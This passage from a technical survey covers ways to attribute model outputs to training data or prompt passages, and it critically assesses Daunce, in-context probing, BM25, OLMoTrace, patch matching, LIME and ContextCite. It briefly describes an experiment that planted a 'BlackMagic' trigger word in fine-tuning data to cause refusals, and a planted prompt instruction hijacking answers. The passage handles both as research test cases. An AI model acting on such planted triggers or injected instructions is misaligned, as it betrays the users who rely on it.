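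These methods require repeating the training, so users of the commercial interfaces described earlier cannot apply them. As with proxies, the scores describe a training procedure rather than the deployed model, even when the developer computes them. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) makes this criticism of retraining-based Data Shapley.

A developer can avoid most of the retraining by calculating its effects. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, tested MAGIC, which works backwards through every training step. Its LDS was 0.91 when they removed 1% of CIFAR-10 and 0.78 when they removed 5%. For a small language model, it was above 0.99 at both percentages. But the calculation differentiates the training run, so it requires the training loss.

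### Perturbing a model many times

With a fine-tuning interface, a user cannot undo the model's original training but can train it further. Daunce, the method of Pan and colleagues, uses this ability to create many slightly different copies of a model. It then looks for examples whose losses rise and fall together across the copies:

1. Start from the target model and draw a random subset of the training examples.
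2. Train a copy briefly on this subset, with a random adjustment to the pull of each example.
3. Repeat until there are K copies.
4. Record the loss of every training example and of the test example under each copy.
5. Score each training example by the covariance between its losses and those of the test example.

For training example i and test example j, the score is

(1/(K − 1)) Σₖ (Lᵢᵏ − L̄ᵢ)(Lⱼᵏ − L̄ⱼ),

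where Lᵢᵏ is the loss on example i under copy k and L̄ᵢ is its average over the copies. Here is a made-up case with four copies of the review classifier:

| | Test review | Review A | Review B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss under copy 1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Loss under copy 2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Loss under copy 3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Loss under copy 4 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| Covariance with the test review | | 0.023 | −0.007 |
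| Correlation with the test review | | 0.84 | −0.89 |

Copies that do well on A tend to do well on the test review, which suggests that learning from A helps with it. Learning from B seems to hurt. A matters more than three times as much as B by covariance, but B matters slightly more by correlation, because correlation ignores how much each loss varies. Pan and colleagues generally use correlation, which prevents a few examples with very large gradients from dominating the ranking.

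### The link to influence functions

When the user has the model's gradients, each copy minimises

(1/n) Σ [Lᵢ(θ) − Lᵢ(θ₀) − 2ξᵢ gᵢ·(θ − θ₀)],

where θ₀ is the target model's weights, gᵢ is the gradient of example i's loss at θ₀, and ξᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1. The derivation leaves out the random subsets and has four steps.

1. Write Δ for the change in the weights, θ − θ₀. For small changes, Lᵢ(θ) − Lᵢ(θ₀) is about gᵢ·Δ plus half of ΔᵀHᵢΔ, where Hᵢ is the matrix of second derivatives of example i's loss.
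2. Setting the gradient of the objective to zero gives Δ = H⁻¹ (1/n) Σ (2ξᵢ − 1)gᵢ, where H is the average of the Hᵢ. The factor 2ξᵢ − 1 is positive or negative with equal probability, so each copy moves along a random mixture of the examples' gradients.
3. This movement changes the loss on example i by about gᵢ·Δ.
4. The covariance between the changes for examples i and j is gᵢᵀCov(Δ)gⱼ. By step 2, Cov(Δ) is proportional to H⁻¹FH⁻¹/n, where F is the average of gᵢgᵢᵀ over the training examples. If F equals H, the score is proportional to gᵢᵀH⁻¹gⱼ, which is the influence-function estimate.

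Pan and colleagues set the variance of 2ξᵢ − 1 to 1, though it is 1/3 for a uniform random number. This doesn't change the ranking, because it multiplies every score by the same constant. The assumption that F equals H matters more. It holds approximately for the log loss if the model fits the data well, but it can fail for other losses. Under the absolute error, for example, H was zero for P and Q, so step 2 would not work. Daunce doesn't require the user to calculate derivatives, but its theoretical justification still depends on the loss.

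### Dropping the gradient term

Pan and colleagues cannot compute gᵢ with only black-box access, so they drop the term 2ξᵢgᵢ·(θ − θ₀), which leaves ordinary fine-tuning on a random subset. They consider the omission harmless because they measured the term's gradients during training and found them small compared with those from the ordinary loss. They add that gradients are small when the target model is close to an optimum.

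This is not quite enough, because the dropped term supplied all the randomness in the derivation. Without it, the copies differ mainly because they train on different subsets, which can supply the randomness instead. Training on a random 30% of the examples amounts to multiplying each example's loss by either 1/0.3 or 0. These factors average 1, and their random deviations from 1 move the weights along the examples' gradients, much as 2ξᵢ − 1 did. The link to influence functions therefore still holds if the target model was at a minimum and each copy trains until it reaches a new one.

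Pan and colleagues tested Daunce on CIFAR-10 with 200 copies, each trained for one pass through a random 30% of the images. They measured the LDS with 2,000 models retrained on random halves of the data. With gradients, Daunce beat TRAK and another method that compresses gradients, and roughly matched an accurate approximation of influence functions. Without gradients, its LDS was only slightly lower. This small difference is better evidence for dropping the term than the size of the term's gradients is. The comparison with TRAK somewhat favours Daunce, because TRAK normally averages over several models and here used one.

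The LDS levels off quickly as the number of copies, K, grows. Pan and colleagues fitted the curve 0.16 × (1 − e^(−0.085K)), which gives 0.09 for 10 copies, 0.13 for 20 and 0.158 for 50. The curve rises very little after that, but they leave open whether the method has an upper limit. In a separate comparison, standard Daunce had an LDS of 0.130 with correlation and 0.124 with covariance.

These experiments only simulated an outsider's position. Pan and colleagues had trained the target network themselves and knew its loss and all of its images and labels. They also tested versions that train the copies on other quantities, such as the squared loss. A user whose interface accepts only data could not run these versions.

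### The study on OpenAI's models

Pan and colleagues then applied Daunce to GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini. They believe this was the first training data attribution on proprietary language models. They took 5,000 examples from MMLU, a set of exam questions, and in 500 of them inserted the word "BlackMagic" at a random place in the question and replaced the answer with a refusal. After fine-tuning each model on all 5,000 examples, they asked it questions containing "BlackMagic" and used Daunce to look for the training examples that caused its refusals.

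The researchers created 50 perturbed versions of each model, each from 512 randomly chosen examples, and calculated losses from the log probabilities that OpenAI's interface returned. For queries that triggered the refusal, the top-ranked examples consistently included altered ones. For other queries, the top-ranked examples were similar in meaning to the query. On two models, the trigger word appeared in a similar grammatical position in the query and the retrieved examples.

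This is weak evidence that the method finds causes. Five examples chosen at random would include at least one altered example 41% of the time, since a tenth of the data was altered. Searching the 5,000 examples for "BlackMagic" would have found all 500 altered ones without any fine-tuning. Pan and colleagues showed sample queries with their top-ranked examples, but did not remove those examples and retrain to see whether the refusals stopped.

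Fifty copies are also few enough for large correlations to arise by chance. A correlation between two unrelated lists of 50 numbers has a standard error of about 0.14, so among 5,000 irrelevant examples, the highest correlation with the test example would probably be about 0.5. The derivation also requires the copies to reach a new minimum, but those trained with the fine-tuning interface probably did not, because one pass through 512 examples in batches of 32 allows only 16 updates.

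### What fine-tuning cannot reach

Daunce ranks only the examples that the user supplies. In the OpenAI study, those were the 5,000 exam questions that Pan and colleagues uploaded. The scores contain no information about OpenAI's own training data, which presumably explains most of how the models answer. If a user uploaded texts that they suspect OpenAI used, the scores would describe how the model responds to more training on those texts, whether or not it had learned from them before.

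The user also has to know how to calculate each example's loss. Pan and colleagues used the log loss, which is reasonable for ordinary fine-tuning on supplied answers. If the provider's code optimised a reward instead, the log losses might still be correlated in informative ways, but the derivation would no longer apply.

Fine-tuning can still reveal something about a hidden loss. Suppose a user trains the small model for one step on P, then starts again from the original model and trains it for one step on Q, with a learning rate of 0.1 and no penalty. If the loss is half the squared error, either step raises the test output from 1 to 1.1. If it is the absolute error, P raises the output to 1.1 and Q raises it to 1.2. In that case, the user can see from the outputs that Q has twice the effect of P, even if the interface hides the learning rate. Their TracIn scores at the finished model have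 the same ratio. But the experiment reflects only the loss that the interface applies, which may differ from the one used in the original training. It also takes one fine-tuning job per candidate, or 5,000 jobs where Daunce used 50.

### Training on the output

The influence-function estimate gᵢᵀH⁻¹gⱼ stays the same if i and j swap places. Training on a test output should therefore change the loss on a training example by about as much as training on that example would change the loss on the output. This suggests a shortcut of training the model once on the output and seeing which training examples' losses change.

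In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) train two models from the same starting weights, taking ten steps to make the output being explained more likely in one and ten to make it less likely in the other. A training example's score is the absolute difference between its losses under the two models. They scale each update by an estimate of how much each weight matters for the training data, so that the models don't forget everything else they have learned.

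They tested the method on two small GPT-2-style models that they had trained from scratch, one on Wikipedia abstracts and one on old books. For each text that a model generated, they took the top-ranked training examples, trained on them for one step and measured how much the probability of the text changed. The table gives the average change in percent:

| Ranking method | Wikipedia, top 1 | Wikipedia, top 10 | Books, top 1 | Books, top 10 |
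|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.6 | 8.8 | 42.9 | 50.0 |
| Keyword search (BM25) | 159.1 | 57.0 | 75.7 | 103.0 |
| Text embeddings (Gecko) | 43.5 | 29.9 | 127.5 | 215.8 |
| Gradients (TrackStar) | 3.9 | 8.9 | 61.7 | 56.2 |
| Training on the output | 133.8 | 77.7 | 98.3 | 355.1 |

Training on the output gave the best top-ten lists, but keyword search or embeddings found better single examples. The test favours examples that change the output after one more training step, which is close to what the method itself measures. Berdoz and colleagues therefore also took four texts from the book model, removed the top 20, 50 or 100 training examples for them, and retrained from scratch. The loss on the texts rose more than when they removed the examples chosen by keyword search, embeddings or gradients. This is stronger evidence, but it comes from only four texts. Taking the absolute value also makes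 it impossible to tell whether an example made the output more or less likely.

The method needs the model's weights and gradients, the loss and the whole training corpus, which it passes through twice. With a fine-tuning interface, a user could try only the half that makes the output more likely, measuring each candidate's loss before and after fine-tuning. This would take one fine-tuning job, but Berdoz and colleagues found that half much weaker. With the top three Wikipedia examples, it changed the output's probability by 22.5%, compared with 83.4% for the other half, 101.2% for both together and 90.8% for keyword search.

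### Changing the prompt instead

Pan and colleagues also have a version of Daunce for users who cannot fine-tune. It keeps the model's weights fixed and creates each "copy" by adding a different 50-token prompt. To find the prompts, they used an existing algorithm that searches for words that lower the loss on a random subset of examples, guided by log probabilities. Because the weights don't change, the derivation from Δ doesn't apply. The CIFAR-10 results don't cover this version either, so the support for it comes from the sample lists in the OpenAI study. In that study, Pan and colleagues had trained the target models through the fine-tuning interface.

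In-context probing is simpler. Jiao, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feasibility of In-Context Probing for Data Attribution*, place one candidate example in the prompt and check whether it raises the model's probability for the correct answer to a test question. A candidate's score is the share of test questions for which it does. To explain a single prediction, a user could instead score each candidate by the change in that prediction's log probability. If adding review A to the prompt raised the probability of "positive" from 0.82 to 0.88, A would score ln(0.88/0.82), or about 0.07.

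The theoretical argument for this method is that, in a simplified transformer, an example in the prompt acts like one step of training on it. Jiao and colleagues tested whether this holds in practice by comparing three scores for each candidate: in-context probing, the effect of one actual training step, and the inner product of gradients. The test questions always came from Alpaca, a dataset of instructions and responses. The rank correlations for two language models were:

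| Source of candidates | Probing and gradients, Pythia-1B | Probing and gradients, Llama-3.2-3B | Training step and gradients, Pythia-1B | Training step and gradients, Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| Question answering | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Questions about a document | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Pre-training text | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

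When the candidates come from another kind of task, the effect of a training step still tracks the gradients, but probing does not. Choosing candidates with content closer to the test questions didn't help. The prompt is therefore a poor substitute for training in the case where an outsider would most want one, because most of a language model's training data is ordinary text rather than questions like the user's own.

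Jiao and colleagues were mainly interested in choosing good training data, which probing does well. Scoring all of Alpaca with Pythia-1B took 10 GPU-hours, compared with 90 for gradients, and models fine-tuned on the examples each method selected performed about equally well. But attribution requires knowing whether an example helped produce the model, and probing measures how useful the example is to the finished model. A review the model never saw in training may be very helpful in a prompt, while one it has memorized may add nothing.

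Two methods that select data equally well may still disagree about individual examples. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods, not including in-context probing, on seven fine-tuned language models. Methods that used different kinds of information, such as gradients and word overlap, agreed little, and their level of agreement depended on the task. Schoenegger and Roth suggest that such methods can still perform similarly in practice because they often agree on which of two examples matters more.

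Probing requires output probabilities but no training, so it would work through a commercial interface that returns them, although Jiao and colleagues tested only open models. To explain one prediction using 5,000 candidate examples, the methods would need roughly:

| Method | Access | Training runs or jobs | Losses or outputs to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Repeatable training | 5,000 | 5,001 |
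| Datamodel, with six runs per example as on CIFAR-10 | Repeatable training | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| One training step per candidate | Fine-tuning interface | 5,000 | 5,001 |
| Daunce with 50 copies | Fine-tuning interface and probabilities | 50 | 250,050 |
| Daunce with 50 prompts | Probabilities | None | More than 760,000, including the prompt search |
| Training on the output | Weights, loss and corpus | 2 | 10,000 |
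| In-context probing | Probabilities | None | 5,001 |

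## Comparing outputs directly with candidate training data

An outsider who has a collection of candidate training data can skip the training runs and look for examples that resemble the output. This doesn't require log probabilities or a fine-tuning interface, so it works even with models that return only text.

When people ask where an output came from, they may be looking for training data that resembles it, supports it, or caused it. Suppose a language model writes "The Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair." A web page with the same sentence but the year 1963 closely resembles the output but contradicts it. A page that says "Seattle put up its famous tower for the fair, which opened in 1962" supports the output in different words. A page is a cause if the model would have been less likely to write the sentence without that page in its training data. The main causes could be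 thousands of travel pages that mention the tower and the fair together without giving a date.

There is a reasonable case for measuring resemblance instead of contribution. As P and Q showed, the same outputs are compatible with many different sets of contributions, and an outsider can't retrain the model to find out which is correct. But anyone can measure resemblance. Defenders of this approach can also argue that similar examples are likely to have been influential, and that many users only want a source they can read. However, a match does not prove that the developer trained on the document, which is the question membership inference tries to answer.

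### Nearest neighbours in an outside embedding space

The simplest method has three steps:

1. Use an embedding model to turn the output and every candidate into vectors.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between the output and each candidate, which is the inner product of their vectors divided by the product of the vectors' lengths.
3. Show the candidates with the highest similarity.

If the test review has the vector (2, 1), its cosine similarity is 0.89 with a training review whose vector is (3, 0) and 0.45 with one whose vector is (0, 2). A classifier outputs only a label, so the user compares inputs instead and treats the labels of the most similar training examples as precedents.

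The kernel regression described earlier also used outside embeddings, but it fitted an importance weight for each example, while here every example has the same weight. With inner products as the measure, P and Q have similarities of 1 and 2 to the test input, so they would get 1/3 and 2/3 of the credit. This split happens to be correct if the training loss was the absolute error, whose derivative is the same for both examples, but it is wrong if the loss was half the squared error.

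Park and colleagues tested nearest neighbours on CLIP models, which learn to give matching images and captions similar vectors. For each of 100 image-caption pairs, they removed the 400 nearest training examples, less than 0.5% of the data, and retrained. The similarity between the image and its caption fell by 0.11, compared with 0.36 when they instead removed the 400 examples that TRAK ranked highest. In one case, the nearest neighbour had a negative TRAK score. They found the neighbours using the model's own embeddings. An outsider usually can't see those and would have to use a different embedding, which might do worse.

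### Ranking by shared words

BM25, a standard formula in text search, ranks documents by the words they share with a query. *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022) used it to show how much of the task is possible without any access to a model. In a common version, each shared word adds

ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5)/(n + 0.5)) × c(k + 1)/(c + kℓ)

to a document's score. N is the number of documents, n is the number that contain the word, and c is how often it occurs in this document. The length factor ℓ is 1 for a document of average length and higher for longer ones, and k is a constant, often 1.2.

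The first factor gives rare words more weight. Suppose 4 of 2,000 training reviews contain "unfulfilling" and 400 contain "drama". For the review "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama", a training review of average length gets 6.1 points for using "unfulfilling" once and 1.6 for using "drama" once. The second factor limits the benefit of repetition, so the training review could never get more than 3.5 points for "drama". BM25 doesn't match synonyms, so a training review that calls a film "unsatisfying" gets no points for that word.

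### Exact matching with OLMoTrace

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that finds word-for-word matches between a model's response and its entire training data. It works with the OLMo models of the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes their training data. For the largest of these models, the data consist of 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool has five steps:

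1. Find every stretch of the response that appears verbatim in the training data, ignoring stretches that lie inside a longer match or run past the end of a sentence.
2. Multiply together the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch and keep the stretches with the lowest products, which tend to be long and unusual. The number kept is 5% of the number of tokens in the response, or 23 stretches for a response of 458 tokens.
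3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each stretch, chosen at random if there are more.
4. Merge overlapping stretches, and merge excerpts from the same document.
5. Rank the documents with BM25, using the prompt and response as the query.

Step 1 uses an index because reading through the whole training set would be far too slow. The index lists every position in the training data, sorted by the text that follows it. To find the longest match starting at a given token, the tool looks up where the response from that token onward would fit in the sorted list. The longest match must be with one of the two neighbouring entries. In a test on 98 conversations, tracing a response took 4.46 seconds on average.

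Many of the matches are only loosely relevant. On a scale from 0 to 3, GPT-4o rated the relevance of the top document at 1.82 on average and the top five at 1.50. Small changes of wording can also hide a source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on code with some variables renamed. Each new name breaks the match into short fragments that many files share. The tool did well on passages of 7 tokens, but on passages longer than 15 it ranked the true source far lower than a rival method did.

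### Passages that state a fact and passages that change the answer

Several studies have compared text search with gradient methods on factual questions. They usually score each method by mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which averages a score over the questions: 1 if the top-ranked passage states the fact, 1/2 if the first such passage is ranked second, and so on. MRR measures whether the passages state the fact, not whether they caused the model's answer. To test for causes, Park and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on encyclopedia abstracts, removed the top-ranked abstracts and trained it again. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, searched all 365 million training passages of a model with 8 billion parameters. They then trained the model for one more step on a top-ranked passage and recorded the change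 in the correct answer's probability.

| Ranking method | MRR, Park and colleagues | Fall in accuracy after removal | MRR, Chang and colleagues | Rise in probability after one step, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap (BM25) | 0.77 | 10% | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Embeddings (Gecko) | Not tested | Not tested | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Gradients (TRAK or TrackStar) | 0.42 | 34% | 0.34 | 2.11 |

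In both studies, text search was better at finding passages that state the fact, while gradient methods were better at finding passages that change the answer. The one-step test somewhat favours gradient methods, but keyword search also did worse in retraining tests by Park and colleagues and by Berdoz and colleagues.

Even a perfect search for supporting passages would miss many causes of a model's predictions. When Park and colleagues removed the abstracts that the dataset's labels linked to each fact, accuracy fell by only 12%. Errors in the automatically generated labels may explain part of this result. Park and colleagues also suggest that a model may combine two facts, for example that the largest pyramid is in Giza and Giza is in Egypt. It may also learn a pattern from "A person from Bulgaria is Bulgarian" and apply it to Korea.

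Sindlinger and colleagues found something similar when they trained a model on Wikipedia. It learned roughly 660 of the 3,221 facts they tested. They then removed the sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, along with many that mentioned only one, and trained a new model. The new model still got about 400 of the 660 right. Some relevant sentences may have escaped the filter, and the test was multiple choice, so a model could sometimes succeed by ruling out other answers. Among the ten sentences that an influence method ranked highest for a fact, 66% mentioned only one half of it and 19% mentioned both.

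Text search can find the training documents behind an output when they contain distinctive words. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on invented facts, such as the value a made-up function always returns. The models could have learned this value only from the documents about that function. The text-search method BM25 found these documents reliably because they contained the function's unique name. TRAK found about 90% of them when each function had one document, but less than 10% when each had 50.

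Yu and colleagues traced much of this failure to the factor 1 − p in the log loss's derivative, described earlier, which here applies to each token. If the model has learned the function's value and predicts it with a probability of 0.99, the factor is 0.01. An irrelevant token with a probability of 0.3 has a factor of 0.7, so it counts 70 times as much. They therefore dropped the factor and scored each document by its ten highest-scoring tokens. With these changes, the share of sources found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points across six gradient methods.

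They also repeated the retraining test on encyclopedia abstracts. At the largest number of removals, the standard version of TRAK lowered accuracy by only 8%, compared with 40% for the version without the loss-derivative factor. Including the true derivative from the end of training therefore made TRAK worse here, which fits the suggestion by Tsai and colleagues that gradients are less informative once the loss has flattened out. An outsider can't use the improved version, because it still needs the model's weights, but the result suggests that not knowing the final derivative matters less than the theorem implies.

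In more capable models, the passages that state a fact and the passages that lead the model to predict it may overlap more. Chang and colleagues compared models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, and found that the passages their gradient method ranked highest were more likely to state the fact in larger models and later in training. But even for the largest model, one training step on a sentence labelled as stating the fact raised the answer's probability by 0.52 points, compared with 0.90 for sentences selected from the same collection using gradients.

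### Matching patches for diffusion models

*Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2025) derives a measure of resemblance between images from the way diffusion models learn. During training, the developer mixes a training image z with random noise to get x = √a·z + √(1 − a)·noise, where a lies between 0 and 1. The network predicts the noise from x, and the loss is the squared error. Predicting the noise is equivalent to predicting the clean image, since either can be calculated from the other and x.

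With a finite training set, there is a formula for the best possible prediction:

1. The expected squared error is lowest when the prediction is the average of the possible answers, weighted by their probabilities.
2. The possible answers are the training images, because x must have come from one of them.
3. By Bayes' rule, the probability that x came from image z is proportional to exp(−‖x − √a·z‖²/(2(1 − a))).

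The optimal denoiser's output is therefore a weighted average of the training images. Suppose there are two single-pixel training images, A with a value of 1 and B with a value of 2. Let √a be 0.8, so 1 − a is 0.36. If x is 1, the weights are 0.61 for A and 0.39 for B, and the best prediction is 1.39.

The effect of removing B depends on the form of the loss. Under the absolute error, the best prediction would be the weighted median, which is 1, and removing B would not change it. Under the squared error, removing B would lower the prediction from 1.39 to 1. The method assumes squared error, the usual choice for diffusion models, but needs no derivatives from the actual training run.

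A perfect denoiser of this kind could only reproduce its training images. To account for new images, Zhao and colleagues use an analysis by Kamb and Ganguli, which assumes that the network predicts each pixel from a small patch around it and treats all positions in an image alike. The best denoiser under these restrictions averages over patches instead of whole images. If xₗ is the noisy patch around pixel l of the generated image, the weight of a training patch u is

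W(u | xₗ) = exp(−‖xₗ − √a·u‖²/(2(1 − a))) / Σᵥ exp(−‖xₗ − √a·v‖²/(2(1 − a))),

where v runs over all patches in the training set. The denominator makes the weights add up to 1. A patch of blue sky thus spreads its weight over many near matches, while an unusual patch may give almost all of its weight to one image. BM25 favours rare words in much the same way.

To score the training images, Zhao and colleagues add noise to the generated image at five levels and calculate the patch weights around every pixel. For each pixel, a training image gets the sum of its 100 largest weights. Its final score is the total over all pixels, averaged over the noise levels. The full method also mixes in weights calculated at half the resolution. The method never queries the model. Because all the scores are positive, it cannot identify training images that made an output less likely, whereas negative representer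 values can identify training examples that lowered a logit.

They measured the LDS on diffusion models trained on cars and horses from CIFAR-10, on all of CIFAR-10 and on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces. For each dataset, the table gives the LDS for real images held out of training, followed by the LDS for generated images:

| Method | Access to the model | Cars and horses | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
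|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel similarity (cosine) | None | 0.08, 0.05 | 0.03, 0.03 | 0.06, 0.04 |
| CLIP similarity (cosine) | None | 0.09, 0.04 | 0.03, 0.02 | 0.11, 0.03 |
| Patch matching | None | 0.25, 0.16 | 0.12, 0.07 | 0.17, 0.14 |
| TRAK | Gradients | 0.11, 0.06 | 0.03, 0.02 | 0.11, 0.07 |
| D-TRAK | Gradients | 0.27, 0.19 | 0.15, 0.11 | 0.23, 0.17 |

On generated images, patch matching reached between 67% and 85% of the LDS of D-TRAK, the best gradient method, and did far better than nearest neighbours. The results for real images are probably slightly too high, since Zhao and colleagues chose the patch sizes and other settings that gave the best LDS on those images. An outsider couldn't tune the method this way for somebody else's model, because computing the LDS requires retraining the model.

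Zhao and colleagues also removed the 1,000 training images, out of 5,000, that each method ranked highest, retrained the model and generated each image again from the same random seed. On faces, the median pixel distance between the old and new images was 14.4 for patch matching, 13.2 for D-TRAK and 10.3 for CLIP similarity. Pixel distance favors patch matching, which also compares pixels, and D-TRAK's removals had a slightly larger effect when they compared the images by CLIP similarity instead. The results are still good evidence that resemblance can identify causes if the measure of resemblance reflects how the model learns.

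### Two models with the same explanation

The main objection to all these methods is that they ignore the model. Suppose two developers fine-tune copies of a language model on the same data. In one training record, a user writes the Space Needle sentence and then asks how tall the tower is. In another, the sentence is part of the answer. Developer A computes the loss on every token, while developer B computes it only on the answers. Later, both models write the sentence.

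BM25 and OLMoTrace would return the same two records for both models. But only developer A trained a model to predict the sentence in the question, so removing the record with that question could matter much more for A's model than for B's. If the records' true effects differ between the models, a method that gives both the same explanation must be wrong about at least one. Zhang and colleagues raise this objection to LAVA, another method that doesn't use the model. They regard LAVA as a way to value data in general rather than to explain a specific model.

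Zhao and colleagues accept that their method gives the same scores for every model trained on a dataset. They call it a "principled guess" and argue that different models share much of the relationship between training data and outputs. Paulo and colleagues found moderate agreement between different language models for one kind of advice, which suggests that part of this relationship is shared. Zhao and colleagues' own experiments are weak evidence on this point because they used only one network architecture per dataset.

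### Users who want a source

One reply is that many users aren't asking what caused an output. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen et al., 2023) distinguishes corroborative attribution, which finds sources that support an output, from contributive attribution, which finds training data that influenced it. A lawyer who uses a model to draft a document needs to know that the document complies with local law, so the relevant statute is useful whether or not the model trained on it. For this purpose, a web search may even be better than a search of the training data, which can be outdated or unreliable.

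If a model reproduces sixty words of an obscure novel, coincidence is very unlikely, and the novelist can show this without gradients. But the model may have learned the passage from a review that quoted it. Worledge and colleagues suggest that evidence of memorisation could require both an exact match and a strong influence on the output.

Supporting sources are also little help in correcting a model. If a chatbot repeats a false claim, a search can find pages that contain the same claim, but deleting them may not change the answer. Worledge and colleagues note that influence methods can have the opposite problem, flagging documents whose content is unrelated to the output. Someone tracing misinformation would want documents that both contain the claim and influenced the model.

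Developers of tracing tools are mostly careful about this distinction. Liu and colleagues warn that OLMoTrace's documents "should not be interpreted as having a causal effect" on an output, or as evidence or citations for it. But in the same paper, they justify searching for overlapping text with the heuristic that such examples are likely to be influential. The retraining results above only partly support that heuristic.

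Steerling-8B is a language model that can retrieve training examples similar to its output. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, under the heading "Similarity not causation", Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) also state that they do not claim these examples influenced the output. They do claim that the similarities reflect how the model itself represents text, because retrieval uses the same encoder as prediction. An outsider who compares texts using a separate embedding model can't make even that claim.

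## Explaining by parts of the input instead

Anyone who can query a commercial model can remove a sentence from a prompt and see whether the answer changes, but an outsider can't remove a document from the model's training data. Some would conclude that a person with output-only access should ask which parts of the input produced the output instead of which training examples mattered.

The training loss plays no role in such an experiment. Three losses gave three different splits of the credit between P and Q but produced the same model, so any method that works from outputs alone must give the same input scores in all three cases. That is the right result here, because the model responds to every input in the same way whichever loss produced it.

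### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which explains one prediction by fitting a simple model to the classifier's outputs on similar inputs. For the review "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama", it works as follows:

1. Make copies of the review with randomly chosen words deleted, such as "handsome suspense drama".
2. Send each copy to the classifier and record the probability of "positive".
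3. Give each copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original review and σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the recorded probabilities from a list of ones and zeros marking which words remain. Its coefficients are the words' scores.

The fit minimises

Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z′))²,

where z is an altered copy, z′ is its list of ones and zeros, π(z) is its weight, f is the classifier and g is the linear model. The user also sets a limit on how many words can have a non-zero score, so that the explanation stays short enough to read.

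The output f(z) can be a label rather than a probability, so LIME works even at the lowest level of access. With 5,000 altered copies, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a random forest's prediction in under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining an image classifier's prediction took about ten minutes. A five-word review has only 32 possible copies, so a user could send all of them to the model.

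### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. The "players" here are parts of the input, and the payoff is the model's output. (Data Shapley applies the same formula to training examples.) If ν(T) is the output when only the parts in T are present, the score of part i among n parts is

φᵢ = Σ [ν(T with i) − ν(T)] / (n × C(n − 1, t)).

The sum runs over every set T that leaves out i, t is the number of parts in T, and C(n − 1, t) is the number of such sets with t parts. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) uses this form. The formula gives the average effect of adding part i over all possible orders of adding the parts.

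Suppose a model's output is 0.1 with neither of two features, 0.5 with A alone, 0.3 with B alone and 0.9 with both. Adding A raises the output by 0.4 if A comes first and by 0.6 if it comes after B, so A's score is the average, 0.5. Adding B raises the output by 0.2 if B comes first and by 0.4 if it comes after A, so B's score is 0.3. The scores sum to 0.8, the full change from 0.1 to 0.9.

No training loss appears anywhere in this calculation. LIME does use a loss, but the analyst chooses it to measure how well the linear model imitates the classifier. The choice still affects the scores. Suppose the analyst fits a linear model with a constant to the same four outputs, either with equal weights or with weights of 1 for the full input, 0.5 when one feature is missing and 0.25 when both are:

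| Method | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Linear fit, squared error, equal weights | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Linear fit, squared error, unequal weights | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| Linear fit, absolute error, unequal weights | 0.6 | 0.4 |

These differences are less troubling than the ones between P and Q, because the analyst knows which loss they used and can report it. Anyone who doubts the choice can repeat the fit with a different one.

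The number of model queries needed to compute exact Shapley values doubles with every added part. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026), which scores documents that a search system has placed in a prompt, treats exact calculation as feasible for about six documents, which requires 64 queries. For more documents, it recommends an approximation with about ten queries per document.

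### Passages in a prompt

Language models often answer from material in the prompt, such as web pages or a contract. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) adapts LIME's approach to find which passages led to a given statement. It deletes random sets of sentences from the prompt, always keeping the question, and computes the probability that the language model would still give its original answer. It then fits a linear model to the logits of these probabilities.

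The fit uses LASSO, a regression with an L1 penalty, which sets most of the coefficients to zero. This suits the problem because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example with 98 sentences, 32 altered prompts were enough, while removing each sentence in turn would have taken 98.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite with two small open models on summaries and question answering. Even with only 32 altered prompts, it consistently matched or beat four alternatives, including removing sentences one at a time and ranking them by their similarity to the answer. When a planted instruction in the prompt hijacked the model's answer, ContextCite ranked the passage containing it first more than 95% of the time.

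One of their measures was the LDS, with sentences in place of training examples. Computing it for a prompt requires more queries but no retraining, so a user can check the explanation against the deployed model. None of the outsider's methods in the earlier sections allow this check.

ContextCite can also show when an answer didn't come from the prompt. If a model answers from what it learned in pre-training, deleting passages has little effect and no passage gets a high score. The user then knows the source is somewhere in the training data, but not where.

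### Parts that matter together

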